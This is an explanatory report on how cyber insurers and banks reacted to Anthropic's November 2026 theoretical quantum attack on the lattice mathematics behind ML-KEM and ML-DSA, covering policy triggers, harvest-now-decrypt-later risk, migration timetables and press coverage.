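# How cyber insurers and the financial sector responded to Anthropic's theoretical attack on lattice encryption

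## Encryption standards, delayed decryption and how a cyber policy works

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published papers describing a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic produced the papers with unreleased versions of its Claude models. The attack does not work at the key sizes in use. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that at those sizes it is far slower than previously known attacks, and that even those are far too slow to matter.

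Banks and cyber insurers still had reason to take an interest, because banks protect payments and customer records with encryption, and insurers pay for some of the damage when that protection fails. Their difficulty is mostly timing. A thief can copy encrypted data many years before anyone can break the encryption, while a cyber policy usually lasts twelve months.

### Agreeing on a key and signing a message

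Most secure connections use two kinds of cryptography, one after the other. Symmetric cryptography, which encrypts most of the data, uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast, and banks commonly use a version called AES. But the sender and recipient both need the key beforehand, and someone opening a bank's website for the first time has had no chance to agree on one with the bank in private.

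Public-key (or asymmetric) cryptography gets around this. Each party has two linked keys, a public one it can give to anyone and a private one it keeps. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse should take longer than any attacker has. *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap from the Bank for International Settlements, describes how TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, combines public-key and symmetric cryptography. The browser and server use a public-key method to agree on a shared secret, a digital signature shows the browser that the server is the bank's, and AES then encrypts everything that follows.

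ML-KEM does the first of those public-key jobs. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (Alagic, Dang and colleagues, 2024) specifies it as a way for two parties to establish a shared secret key over a public channel, where anybody may be listening. Roughly, the customer's computer sends the bank a public key, the bank uses it to wrap a random secret and sends the result back, and only the private key on the customer's computer can unwrap it. The wrapping is the "encapsulation" in the standard's name.

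ML-DSA is used for digital signatures. Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* that a digital signature identifies the signatory and exposes any unauthorised change to the signed data, and that the recipient can later use it to prove to a third party who signed. Signing does not hide the data. A failure of ML-DSA could therefore let outsiders impersonate other people, whereas a failure of ML-KEM could let them read private messages.

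### What a large quantum computer would break

For decades, two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, have done both jobs. RSA relies on multiplication that is quick to do but hard to undo: no ordinary computer can recover two large prime numbers from their product at the sizes in use. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different calculation that is similarly hard to reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would reverse both on a large enough quantum computer. It would run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the key's length, so longer keys add little protection. The attacker uses the public key to compute the private one. Auer and colleagues explain that the attacker can then forge the owner's signature or recover the AES key and read the data.

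AES itself is much more resistant to quantum attack. Grover's search algorithm, the relevant quantum method, gives only a quadratic speed-up, which cuts the search for a 256-bit key from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, still far too many to carry out. The public-key exchange that delivers the AES key is the weak point.

Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer of the necessary size, and forecasts of its arrival vary widely. *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated on 4 December 2026, lists estimates from 2030 to more than thirty years away. In a 2024 survey of specialists that Auer and colleagues cite, 27% expected such a machine within ten years and half expected one within fifteen.

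The replacement is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a set of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers but rest on problems that cryptographers believe to be hard for quantum computers as well. NIST invited proposals in 2016 and published its first standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in August 2024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with an extra algebraic pattern that makes the methods more efficient. Because they share this foundation, one line of research could raise questions about both. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to move to them faster. That advice still makes sense, since RSA and elliptic curves would fall to a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs.

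Some systems hedge by using old and new methods together. The IETF, the body that sets internet protocols, defines hybrid key exchange as running several key-exchange methods at once and combining their outputs, so that the connection stays secure as long as one of them does. The usual pairing is ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If somebody broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer next year, the elliptic curve would still protect the connection. But once a large quantum computer exists, the elliptic curve gives no protection and security depends on ML-KEM alone. This is presumably one reason a panel of academic and industry cryptographers encouraged hybrids built on different mathematical foundations in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). NIST has already chosen a backup to ML-KEM, called HQC, that does not use lattices.

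The same panel recommended designing systems so that their operators can replace a single method quickly. This is called cryptographic agility. NIST's definition covers hardware and firmware as well as software, and requires that operations continue during the change. Many financial systems lack this agility. Auer and colleagues give the example of TLS 1.2, an older version of the web protocol that is still widely used. It cannot support post-quantum methods, so its users must move to TLS 1.3 before they can start adopting them. Payment terminals in shops are also difficult to adapt, because post-quantum keys are much larger and the terminals have little spare computing power.

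### Harvest now, decrypt later

Agility protects future messages but not those that somebody has already copied. An attacker can steal encrypted data today and keep it until there is a way to read it, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later".

The attacker first copies the data, either by tapping a line or by breaking into a file store. A recorded web connection includes the encrypted traffic and the opening exchange between the two computers, which contains their public keys. The attacker then stores the recording, perhaps for many years. The owner may never know, because traffic can be copied from a line without disturbing it. Once a quantum computer can work out the private keys from the stored public ones, the attacker recovers the AES key that protected the connection and reads the whole conversation. If a bank adopted ML-KEM in 2027, that helps protect its connections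 from then on, but not those recorded in 2026.

A thief who steals encrypted files is less certain to be able to read them later than one who records encrypted connections. *Stolen Encrypted Data Could Be Read Years Later* (Hinton, 2026), an article for the trade site Cyber Insurance News, opens with a thief who copies a company's encrypted customer files and decrypts them years afterwards. A company's exposure to this depends on how it kept its keys. If it encrypted the files with AES-256 and the thief got no copy of the key in any form, Shor's algorithm cannot be used to decrypt them. If the thief also took a copy of the AES key wrapped with RSA or an elliptic curve, the files are as exposed as a recorded connection. Wrapping keys this way is ordinary practice, and Auer and colleagues note that the European Payments Council recommends public-key methods for it.

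A quantum computer may not be the only way to decrypt the stored data. Hinton's definition allows for "a quantum computer or new method", and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

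An organisation's risk depends on how long its data must stay secret. Hinton reports a test from the quantum researcher Michele Mosca, in which an organisation adds the years its data must stay secret to the years it will need to move to new encryption, then compares the total with the years until a code-breaking quantum computer arrives. If a lender must keep loan files secret for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption, the total is fifteen. If the computer arrives in twelve years, the lender is already late, and any file it sends under the old method after the second year will become readable before its ten years are up. The risk is much smaller for a payment card that expires in three years.

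Signatures mostly do not have this problem. A bank checks the signature on a payment order when the order arrives, and somebody who records a genuine signature today gains no hidden text to read later. Auer and colleagues point out that a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the attack. A bank that has stopped trusting its old signing keys by then is safe from such forgeries.

They add an exception for signatures that must stay valid for a long time. A borrower who signs a mortgage digitally in 2026 may still be repaying it when quantum computers can forge the signature, so the parties may need to re-sign or countersign it with a post-quantum method. The exception also covers devices that check signatures on software updates, because manufacturers may have to build in the post-quantum check from the start.

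Engineers have begun replacing key exchange before signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and the remote-login software OpenSSH among the products that already support or use ML-KEM. ML-DSA is only beginning to appear, mainly for signing software and certificates, and Ryan attributes the lag to the greater urgency of guarding against later decryption. For an insurer, the two risks differ mainly in timing. A forged payment order would normally cause a loss soon after it was sent, whereas the harm from reading a stolen recording could come fifteen years after the theft.

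### What a cyber policy covers, and when

A cyber policy usually lasts twelve months, though some run for several years. The policyholder pays a premium, and the insurer agrees to pay certain losses up to a limit, after the policyholder has paid an initial amount called the retention. Cover ends with the term unless both sides agree to renew. At renewal, the insurer can ask new questions or change the price or wording, which is how the market adapts to risks it did not foresee.

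Most sizable companies buy cyber insurance through a broker, who acts for the buyer. The broker helps with the application, takes it to several insurers, negotiates terms and often helps to present a claim after an incident. Much of a broker's value comes from reading the policy wording, because two policies with the same price and limit can differ on whether a given loss is covered by this year's insurer, last year's or neither.

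The cover has two parts. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own costs. If an intruder copies a dental practice's patient files, these include an investigator to work out what happened, a lawyer to advise on the practice's legal duties, and letters to patients. Hinton describes the cost of notifying people as a standard first-party item. First-party cover usually also includes income the practice loses while its computers are down. Third-party cover pays for the legal defence and any settlement or damages when others bring claims, such as a lawsuit by a patient. Many policies extend it to investigations by a regulator.

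The policy that pays for a loss is the one in force when a specified event, called the trigger, occurs. In household insurance the trigger is normally the damage itself, so if a roof burns in May, the policy in force in May pays. Cyber insurance tends to use later events. Third-party cover is usually claims-made, so it applies to claims first made against the policyholder during the term, even if the underlying incident is older. First-party cover commonly has a discovery trigger, so the policy in force when the policyholder discovers the incident pays. Many policies also set a retroactive date and exclude acts or incidents before it.

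Suppose the dental practice renews its policy every January and has a retroactive date of 1 January 2024. The intruder copies the files in October 2025, the practice finds out in March 2026, and a patient sues in June. The 2026 policy pays for the letters and the lawsuit, although the theft happened in the previous policy year. If the practice had changed insurers in January 2026, and the new insurer had set the retroactive date at the start of its own policy, the new insurer would owe nothing because the theft came before that date. The old insurer would probably owe nothing either, because its policy ended before anybody discovered the theft or sued.

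That gap arose when only five months passed between theft and discovery. Hinton points out that a thief might decrypt stored files years after the policy in force at the time of the theft has expired.

Insurers also worry about accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a year above $20 million would be very rare. If a single cause with the same 1% chance triggers all of them, the long-run average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred, on average. A fire insurer can avoid this by not covering every house in the same street. That is much harder with encryption, because a law firm in Leeds and a hospital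 in Ohio may well use the same browsers and the same key exchange. Insurers pass part of such risks on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but a reinsurer that covers many insurers can be exposed to the same cause through all of them.

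## How insurers and banks saw the quantum risk before the announcement

Well before November 2026, insurers were asking whether quantum code-breaking could cause losses under many policies at once. In July, the headline of Snape's *Forget AI* (2026), in the trade magazine Insurance Business, suggested quantum computing could be the next systemic threat in cyber insurance. Three months later, John Buselli of IBM told an industry conference in New York that he did not expect a catastrophe.

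Buselli gave the keynote at the Zywave Cyber Risk Conference in late October, answering questions from Jacqueline Goralczyk, chief compliance officer of the nanotechnology company NY CREATES. *IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe* (Hinton, 2026) reported the session. Buselli has spent ten years at IBM Research working almost entirely on quantum safety. IBM builds quantum computers and sells tools and services that protect against them. Because alarm helps IBM sell that protection, his reassurance probably deserves a little more weight than his advice on what companies should do.

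### Why Buselli did not expect a catastrophe

Goralczyk asked whether quantum computing could become a "cat event", the industry's term for a single event that produces a great many claims. Buselli said he did not think so, though he would not rule it out. He trusted governments and advisory bodies to prompt most organisations to act, and thought those that lagged might become victims. His forecast therefore depends on most organisations replacing their encryption in time.

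He expected any catastrophe to spread from one company to its trading partners. He worried most about payment networks, including ACH, the US system that carries wages and bill payments between bank accounts. Banks have to settle with each other every day, and he said an attacker could disrupt this by altering only a few records.

For example, suppose one bank's customers send $500 million to another bank's customers, and $490 million comes back. If the banks settle only the difference, the first bank owes $10 million at the end of the day. A forged order sending another $5 million from the first bank to the second would add about half a percent to the day's payments but raise the amount the first bank owes by half, to $15 million.

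Buselli thought the upgrade itself was the most likely point of failure. Trading partners will have to coordinate their changes in cryptography and keep their settings compatible. "We don't do that very well yet," he said.

He also expected the first owners of a code-breaking machine, mostly China and the United States, to use it sparingly. He compared them to the Allies in the Second World War, who let some attacks go ahead so as not to reveal that they could read German Enigma messages. A government might use the machine to learn an opponent's intentions before a negotiation. He expected economic disruption to come later, and thought other bad actors might get access in the latter part of the 2030s.

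If a foreign government secretly read companies' messages, insurers would avoid early claims but would also have little information about the attacks. Ransomware victims claim quickly because the gang announces itself, whereas a company that does not know its messages have been read would not file a claim. The practice could therefore go on for years without appearing in any insurer's records.

Buselli also could not say when the loss occurs in a case of harvest now, decrypt later. He said a company may know when a thief took its data, but not when the thief decrypted it or whether the thief used a quantum computer or an ordinary method. Goralczyk wondered whether a regulator would date such an event to 2027 or to 2030, when the company found out. She said lawyers have often told clients after a theft that they were fine because the data was encrypted, and she expected that advice to change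 soon.

Buselli thought the problem was smaller than it might seem. A quantum attack will be expensive, so records that nobody will care about in ten years make poor targets. He also saw no practical risk to stored files for the next twenty or thirty years, because companies usually protect them with symmetric encryption. But files are at greater risk than he suggested if a company wraps their keys with RSA or an elliptic curve.

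### Questions for underwriters, and the missing price

An underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Buselli's first question for applicants was whether they have a cryptographic inventory, a record of where they use encryption and which methods. He said most companies have never managed their cryptography because it came built into the products they bought. He did not expect anyone to finish an inventory, since systems keep changing, so he recommended working on it continuously. His next question was which data matters most.

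IBM sells help with the first of these, the inventory. Barrow, in *IBM Consulting and InfoSec Global collaborate on visibility and control*, describes a partnership that offers customers tools for finding and listing their cryptography. The advice is still sound, and Auer and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements with no such product to sell, also treat the inventory as a foundation for the whole transition. The trade site Insurance Thought Leadership, in *Countdown to 'Q-Day' for Cyber Insurers*, went further and urged insurers to examine their own transition plans as well as their clients'.

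An underwriter can use an inventory to judge whether one applicant is better prepared than another, but not to set a price. Buselli said that nobody had shown him how to price the risk. In April, Centeno (2026), writing for a professional society of liability underwriters, had listed how to price "long-tail quantum risk" among the questions insurers now faced. Claims on a long-tail risk can arrive many years after the event that caused them.

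The risk of quantum decryption is hard to price because insurers usually rely on past claims. If two in every hundred similar companies claim each year, and the average claim is $200,000, the expected cost is $4,000 per policy. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin. Nobody has yet made a claim for quantum decryption, so an underwriter would have to guess when a capable quantum computer will arrive, how much of the applicant's traffic somebody has already recorded, and whether the computer's owner would think the recording worth decrypting.

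AI was already making past claims a poorer guide for cyber insurers, independently of any quantum risk. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon, quoted in Insurance Times, said that AI had cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from months to minutes. Insurers reprice on the assumption that they will have time to watch losses develop, and Kus said that past claim frequencies were no longer enough to predict future ones. Tristan Fletcher, who runs the insurance technology firm ChAI Protect, told the same magazine that losses might start to cluster because many policyholders share the same software.

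Neither of them estimated how much this changed premiums. According to Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives, underwriters were moving towards active surveillance of policyholders and partnerships with security firms. An insurer that already monitors its policyholders' systems during the year can also check their encryption fairly cheaply.

### Black Kite's count

Black Kite, which rates companies' cyber security from the outside, began making such checks on 21 October 2026. Hinton (2026) obtained its first figures and reported them in *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside*. More than 68,600 of the roughly 330,000 companies that Black Kite monitors, or about 21%, had at least one internet-facing system that supported hybrid post-quantum key exchange.

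Black Kite scans only what is visible from the public internet. A company counts towards the 21% if one of its public systems offers hybrid key exchange, even if none of its other systems does. Black Kite cannot examine traffic between internal systems, encrypted files in storage or private links to business partners, and Ferhat Dikbiyik, its head of research, could not say how much that leaves out. The scan does cover the traffic that an outsider can most easily record today.

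Dikbiyik also warned that many of the 68,600 had probably done nothing themselves. Some of the largest cloud and content delivery providers turn on hybrid key exchange by default, and Cloudflare has done so for the sites it serves since 2022. A shop whose website runs through Cloudflare would therefore pass the check even if its owner had never heard of ML-KEM. This protects the connection between the customer and Cloudflare, but the connection from Cloudflare to the shop's own server may still use older encryption.

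Black Kite has not measured how many companies got the protection this way. It also has no breakdown by sector or size, and no earlier count for comparison. The 21% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these companies that had deliberately begun upgrading their public systems, and the true share may be far lower.

The scan also found more than 500 companies, about one in 630, with at least one server that needs reconfiguring before it can support post-quantum methods. These servers use an old form of RSA key exchange that lacks forward secrecy, the property that keeps past sessions safe if someone later steals the server's private key. "Harvest now, decrypt later" is therefore already an ordinary cyber risk for these companies, because a thief who records their traffic now and steals the key later can read it without a quantum computer.

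Insurers and brokers use Black Kite's ratings to screen applicants. Applications that score above a set threshold on its ransomware index typically go to a human underwriter instead of through an automated process. Bob Maley, the company's security chief, said several insurance customers asked about the quantum feature as soon as Black Kite announced it. Black Kite sells the feature, so his account is not independent evidence of demand. Maley did not say that any insurer had changed a price because of the feature.

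Maley told Hinton that insurers price risk over the next twelve months, and that "a quantum-capable adversary is not a twelve-month risk". He thinks the collection of encrypted data is a risk within that period, and that insurers should be asking about it. But the losses an insurer learns about by asking could fall on a later policy, perhaps a competitor's. At least one insurer, Cowbell, had added explicit cover for quantum computing to one of its policies in April.

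### The banks' timetables

Banks had a more practical problem than insurers, because they have to replace the encryption themselves. They planned backwards from two dates. Auer and colleagues report that NIST intends to deprecate RSA, or discourage its use, after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share security information, pointed out in its 2025 position paper *The Timeline for Post Quantum Cryptographic Migration* that these dates matter to banks whether or not a quantum computer has arrived, because banks have to follow common standards to deal with one another.

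Trade bodies and officials gave similar timetables. In *Quantum Migration* (2025), GFMA wrote on behalf of large banks that the risk would become material between 2030 and 2035. It reported that regulators wanted banks to finish planning by 2027 or 2028, and gave deadlines of 2030 or 2031 for upgrading critical functions and 2035 for everything else. In January 2026, the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) suggested 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems and 2035 overall. The group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, stressed that it was not setting regulatory expectations.

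The forecasts behind these dates became more worrying during 2026. HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* cited a survey in which experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035 at 28% to 49%. In the previous year's edition, which Auer and colleagues used, the range was 19% to 34% for the following ten years. HSBC also noted that when it began its quantum programme four years earlier, a widely cited estimate for breaking a common size of RSA key was 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google's latest estimate was below one million. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare had brought the target dates for their own upgrades forward to 2029.

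A bank needs years for this partly because it does not know where all its encryption is. GFMA expected the inventory alone to take years and warned that none would be complete. Much of the remaining work depends on others. American Banker's *Why banks must treat quantum threats as a present risk* quoted a security architect at the RSAC conference, who described how one encryption function may rely on a free software library, which relies on another vendor, which is still waiting for a standard. Speakers at the conference were already calling the deadline "Y2Q", after the Y2K bug.

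Other banks also cause delays. FS-ISAC warned that a bank may have to keep its old encryption running for the sake of slower partners. Auer and colleagues wrote that every organisation still using an old method must approve the date for switching it off. Buselli saw much the same weakness in payment networks.

The last comparable change, the move from SHA-1 to SHA-2, was slow. Both are methods for producing a short fingerprint of a file, which lets a computer detect whether the file has changed. Auer and colleagues recount that researchers found weaknesses in SHA-1 in the early 2000s and that SHA-2 has been available since 2002. Researchers carried out a practical attack on SHA-1 in 2017. NIST retired it in 2022 but set the final phase-out for the end of 2030, 28 years after SHA-2 became available.

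By late 2026 most banks seem to have known about the quantum risk but done little about it. In 2025 FS-ISAC complained of "crypto-procrastination" and said that financial firms had not turned official recommendations into tactical plans. Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, surveyed 60 institutions and found that most recognised the risk but few had concrete plans, according to Deloitte's *Post quantum readiness for Swiss financial institutions*. On 19 November 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, called for "immediate action". It warned that a quantum computer could undermine critical market functions within five years and said that preparation across the sector was still at an early stage (Seers and Lang, 2026, *Global Securities Watchdog Urges Immediate Action on Quantum Risks to Finance*).

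The WFE, which represents stock exchanges, agreed that firms should prepare but thought some of the regulators' urgency might be premature, given the state of the technology. GFMA agreed on the need to move quickly but wanted supervisors to press banks through existing inspections and resilience tests instead of writing new rules.

Nearly all this planning was about replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Most banks planned to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both of which GFMA recommended. GFMA also listed SLH-DSA, a signature standard that does not use lattices, as a conservative backup. Auer and colleagues cautioned that the new methods "have not yet stood the test of time" and might need changes. Partly for this reason, they recommended cryptographic agility.

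Official advice differed on whether organisations should combine post-quantum methods with conventional ones in case the new methods had a flaw. NIST and the US National Security Agency were confident enough in the new methods not to require these hybrids. The German and French cyber security agencies wanted organisations to use post-quantum methods only in hybrids where possible. The central banks of France and Germany had already tried this, sending test payment messages to each other over a hybrid connection.

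Bank planners knew that the new standards might be weak, but they gave this risk much less attention than the failure of the old ones. FS-ISAC advised banks to design for agility from the start, but its phased plan left full adoption to the last phase, due to end by 2035. A bank following that plan could have ML-KEM in its most important systems for several years before it could replace the algorithm quickly.

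### HAWK and the speed of replacement

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering but nobody had deployed. The company said the attack did not affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

The payments news site PYMNTS covered the result the same week in *Frontier AI Finds Cracks in the Math Behind Bank Security*. The headline overstated the case, since no bank relied on HAWK and the other main result Anthropic announced that day concerned a deliberately weakened version of AES. But the article itself stated that AI could not break the encryption protecting bank accounts, and discussed what would happen if that changed faster than banks could respond.

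Banks have treated a change of encryption as a long programme, assuming they will have years of warning before a method becomes unsafe. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours. PYMNTS argued that if AI can find weaknesses that much faster, banks may get less warning. Even with a sound replacement available, a bank might be unable to find every payment terminal, cash machine and old core system that uses the broken method. PYMNTS suggested that banks write the duty to upgrade into their vendor contracts.

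PYMNTS thought banks could also use the same advanced models to find their encryption and coordinate the change, and speakers at RSAC had made similar suggestions in the spring. One speaker warned that AI-written cryptographic code could break rules human programmers must follow, so banks would still have to check it.

The attack on HAWK was fairly weak evidence that banks would soon have to make such a change in a hurry. NIST publishes candidates so that researchers can attack them before anyone depends on them, and several had failed before AI played any part. SIKE, an earlier candidate, fell to an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Unlike HAWK and SIKE, ML-KEM and ML-DSA had already become standards, and banks were basing their plans for the next decade on them.

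## 30 November: what Anthropic published and what insurers first read

Late on 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical foundation of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One describes a quantum attack on that foundation. Insurers could read about the attack a few hours earlier in Owens's *Anthropic reportedly breaks heavy duty encryption standard* (2026), published in the US edition of Insurance Business. The headline continued, "raising new questions for cyber insurers". The attack does not work on the keys that banks and browsers use, so the headline's claim about a broken standard is much weaker than its claim about insurers.

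### Faster only on much larger keys

Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published its assessment the same day as the papers. The group found that the new attack takes vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best attacks already known. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, and a quantum step takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

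The attack beats the older ones only on lattices much larger than those in the standards. Cryptographers call this an asymptotic result because it concerns how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. In an invented example, an old attack on a key of size n needs 2^n steps and a new one needs n^20. At size 100, the old attack needs about 10^30 steps and the new one 10^40, so the new one is about ten billion times slower. At size 200, the old attack needs about 10^60 steps and the new one about 10^46, so the new one is more than a hundred trillion times faster. A bank with keys of size 100 is no worse off after the discovery, but it has learned that longer keys would help less than it thought.

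The review group described Anthropic's result in much the same way. The speed-up appears as each structured piece of the lattice grows, so if the standards scaled up by enlarging those pieces, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep the size of each piece fixed and reach higher security levels by using more pieces. A bank that chooses a higher level therefore does not move towards the sizes that favour the attack, and the group recommended the highest level each application can support.

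The group wrote that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. For comparison, the number of operations completed by a computer running a billion billion every second since the Big Bang would have 36 digits. The group had used AI models to help optimise the attack and had made assumptions that favoured the attacker.

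Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told the US broadcaster NPR that the attack matters only "in a world where there are quantum computers larger than the Earth or more". Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) repeated the remark. Vaikuntanathan does not work for Anthropic, but *21 Top Cryptographers Form Review Group* (Faisal, 2026) lists him as a member of the review group, so his view is not an independent check on the group's.

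The internet company Cloudflare separately estimated that the attack would need billions of logical qubits or more, and called the research "purely theoretical", according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). A logical qubit is made of many physical qubits, combined to correct errors so that it computes reliably. Today's machines have only thousands of qubits. Cloudflare uses ML-KEM to protect its customers' sites, so it has an interest in the standard being sound, but its conclusion matches the group's.

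Anthropic also said that it had tested whether the method could threaten widely used systems and found that it could not. The review group's cost estimate is better evidence than Anthropic's statement, because a company might play down a result like this to avoid blame for causing alarm, or play it up to advertise its model.

### Less confidence in structured lattices, more in unstructured ones

The attack exploits the algebraic pattern that makes structured lattices efficient. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern, so methods that use them are slower but may give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but Otto reported that the company still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available". The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

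Anthropic also reported that it had searched for better attacks using ordinary computers and found none against mainstream lattice methods, structured or unstructured. It found no better quantum attack on the unstructured methods either. The review group regarded this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured methods are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked, and the group urged AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

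The main consequence for banks is that they may have to replace the new standards earlier than planned. The group wanted NIST and similar bodies to prioritise standardising more public-key methods with different designs, even if they were less efficient. Less efficient methods would be hard to run on payment terminals, which are already short of space.

The group still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, along with hybrids and cryptographic agility. It argued that organisations that delayed would go on relying on older systems, which an attacker could break with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack needs. If a bank paused its upgrade because of Anthropic's papers, anyone recording its traffic in the meantime would collect more data that a much smaller quantum computer could decrypt.

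Ryan advised organisations that already use the standards to change nothing for now, because he thought the mistakes they could make by hurrying to replace keys or settings posed a greater risk to their data than the attack did. He also thought cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards' keys, which he expected to take weeks or months.

The reassurance applies to the attack as it stood on 30 November. The review group thought improvements were likely soon and left open whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentioned a separate recent attack on structured lattices, which builds on an OpenAI result, needs no quantum computer and offers only a slight theoretical gain. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher who read Anthropic's work before publication, wrote that the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude".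 If so, looking for improvements may take much less of an expert's time than before.

### Rumours, then a headline

Rumours had been spreading for several days. Researchers in the field heard about the finding after a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November. On Friday 27 November, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that the breakthrough would pose no imminent danger to any system in use. The next day the Guardian reported talk of important cryptographic findings at the leading AI companies. *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade*, on the news aggregator Semblen, quotes Aaronson as "virtually certain" that the companies were sitting on "bombshells".

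The most alarming rumour was that an AI company could break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Elon Musk posted that he had heard this from "a few people". A practical attack on RSA would have been far more urgent for banks than a theoretical one on lattices, because most banks still depend on RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said on Saturday that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat, and that public information did not support the rumours about RSA. By Monday, Germany's cyber security agency was looking into the claim. Anthropic's papers turned out to have nothing to do with RSA, although Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a second, unrelated set of findings on 5 December.

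The review group's launch that Sunday added to the speculation. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced it on X and then had to explain that it was not an Anthropic group, as Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. The statement promised on the group's website had still not appeared by Monday morning, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026), so journalists writing before Anthropic's announcement could not consult it.

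Better information began to appear on Monday, when Reuters reported that Anthropic was about to announce something about the security of post-quantum encryption and Wired said the subject was likely lattices. Tangermann (2026) relayed both reports in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* and wrote that the size of any real threat was still unclear.

Insurance Business published at 18:35 UTC, early afternoon in New York. Its summary line read that Anthropic "is said to have found a way to crack" ML-KEM, and named Amazon, the US National Security Agency and Signal as users. The Guardian's report named the same three. The web address of that report refers to the announcement as still to come, so the newspaper probably published a first version before the announcement, and Owens may well have relied on it.

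NPR's story, Brumfiel's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), followed about an hour and a half later with a more careful headline. Its summary line added that the attack might never be usable. Three independent researchers who had reviewed the work told NPR they thought the attack was possible in theory but completely impractical. Anthropic announced the papers at about 23:00 UTC, judging by the timestamp encoded in the ID of its post on X. The Associated Press also put "theoretical" in its headline, which ABC News carried that evening on *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026).

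The Australian edition of Insurance Business published *Anthropic reportedly breaks heavy duty encryption standard* on 1 December, with the same summary line as the US edition.

| Time (UTC) | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November, 18:35 | Insurance Business, US edition (Owens) | "reportedly breaks" |
| 30 November, about 20:10 | NPR (Brumfiel) | "a theoretical way to crack" |
| 30 November, about 23:00 | Anthropic's post on X | "theoretical papers" |
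| 1 December, by 00:41 | Associated Press, on ABC News | "a theoretical way to crack" |
| 1 December, 10:35 | Insurance Business, Australian edition (Owens) | "reportedly breaks" |

The US headline is partly excusable because Anthropic had published nothing when it ran, and the review group's page was probably still empty. The word "reportedly" also marked the claim as second-hand. The Australian edition is harder to excuse because it appeared more than eleven hours after the papers became public, when anyone could read the group's assessment.

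The magazine may have scheduled it in advance. The two copies have consecutive article numbers, with the Australian one first, which suggests that somebody created both on 30 November and left one to appear the next day. Either way, an underwriter in Sydney who saw the headline that evening was reading a rumour about a document that was already public.

### What it means to break an encryption method

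Cryptographers often call a method broken when somebody finds an attack that needs less computation than the method's designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. Suppose a cipher should take 2^128 steps to break and a researcher finds a way to do it in 2^120. Many cryptographers would call the cipher broken because the attack takes only 1/256 as many steps, although a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 42 billion years. Cryptographers take such results seriously because later researchers may improve on them, and they would rather replace a method before that happens.

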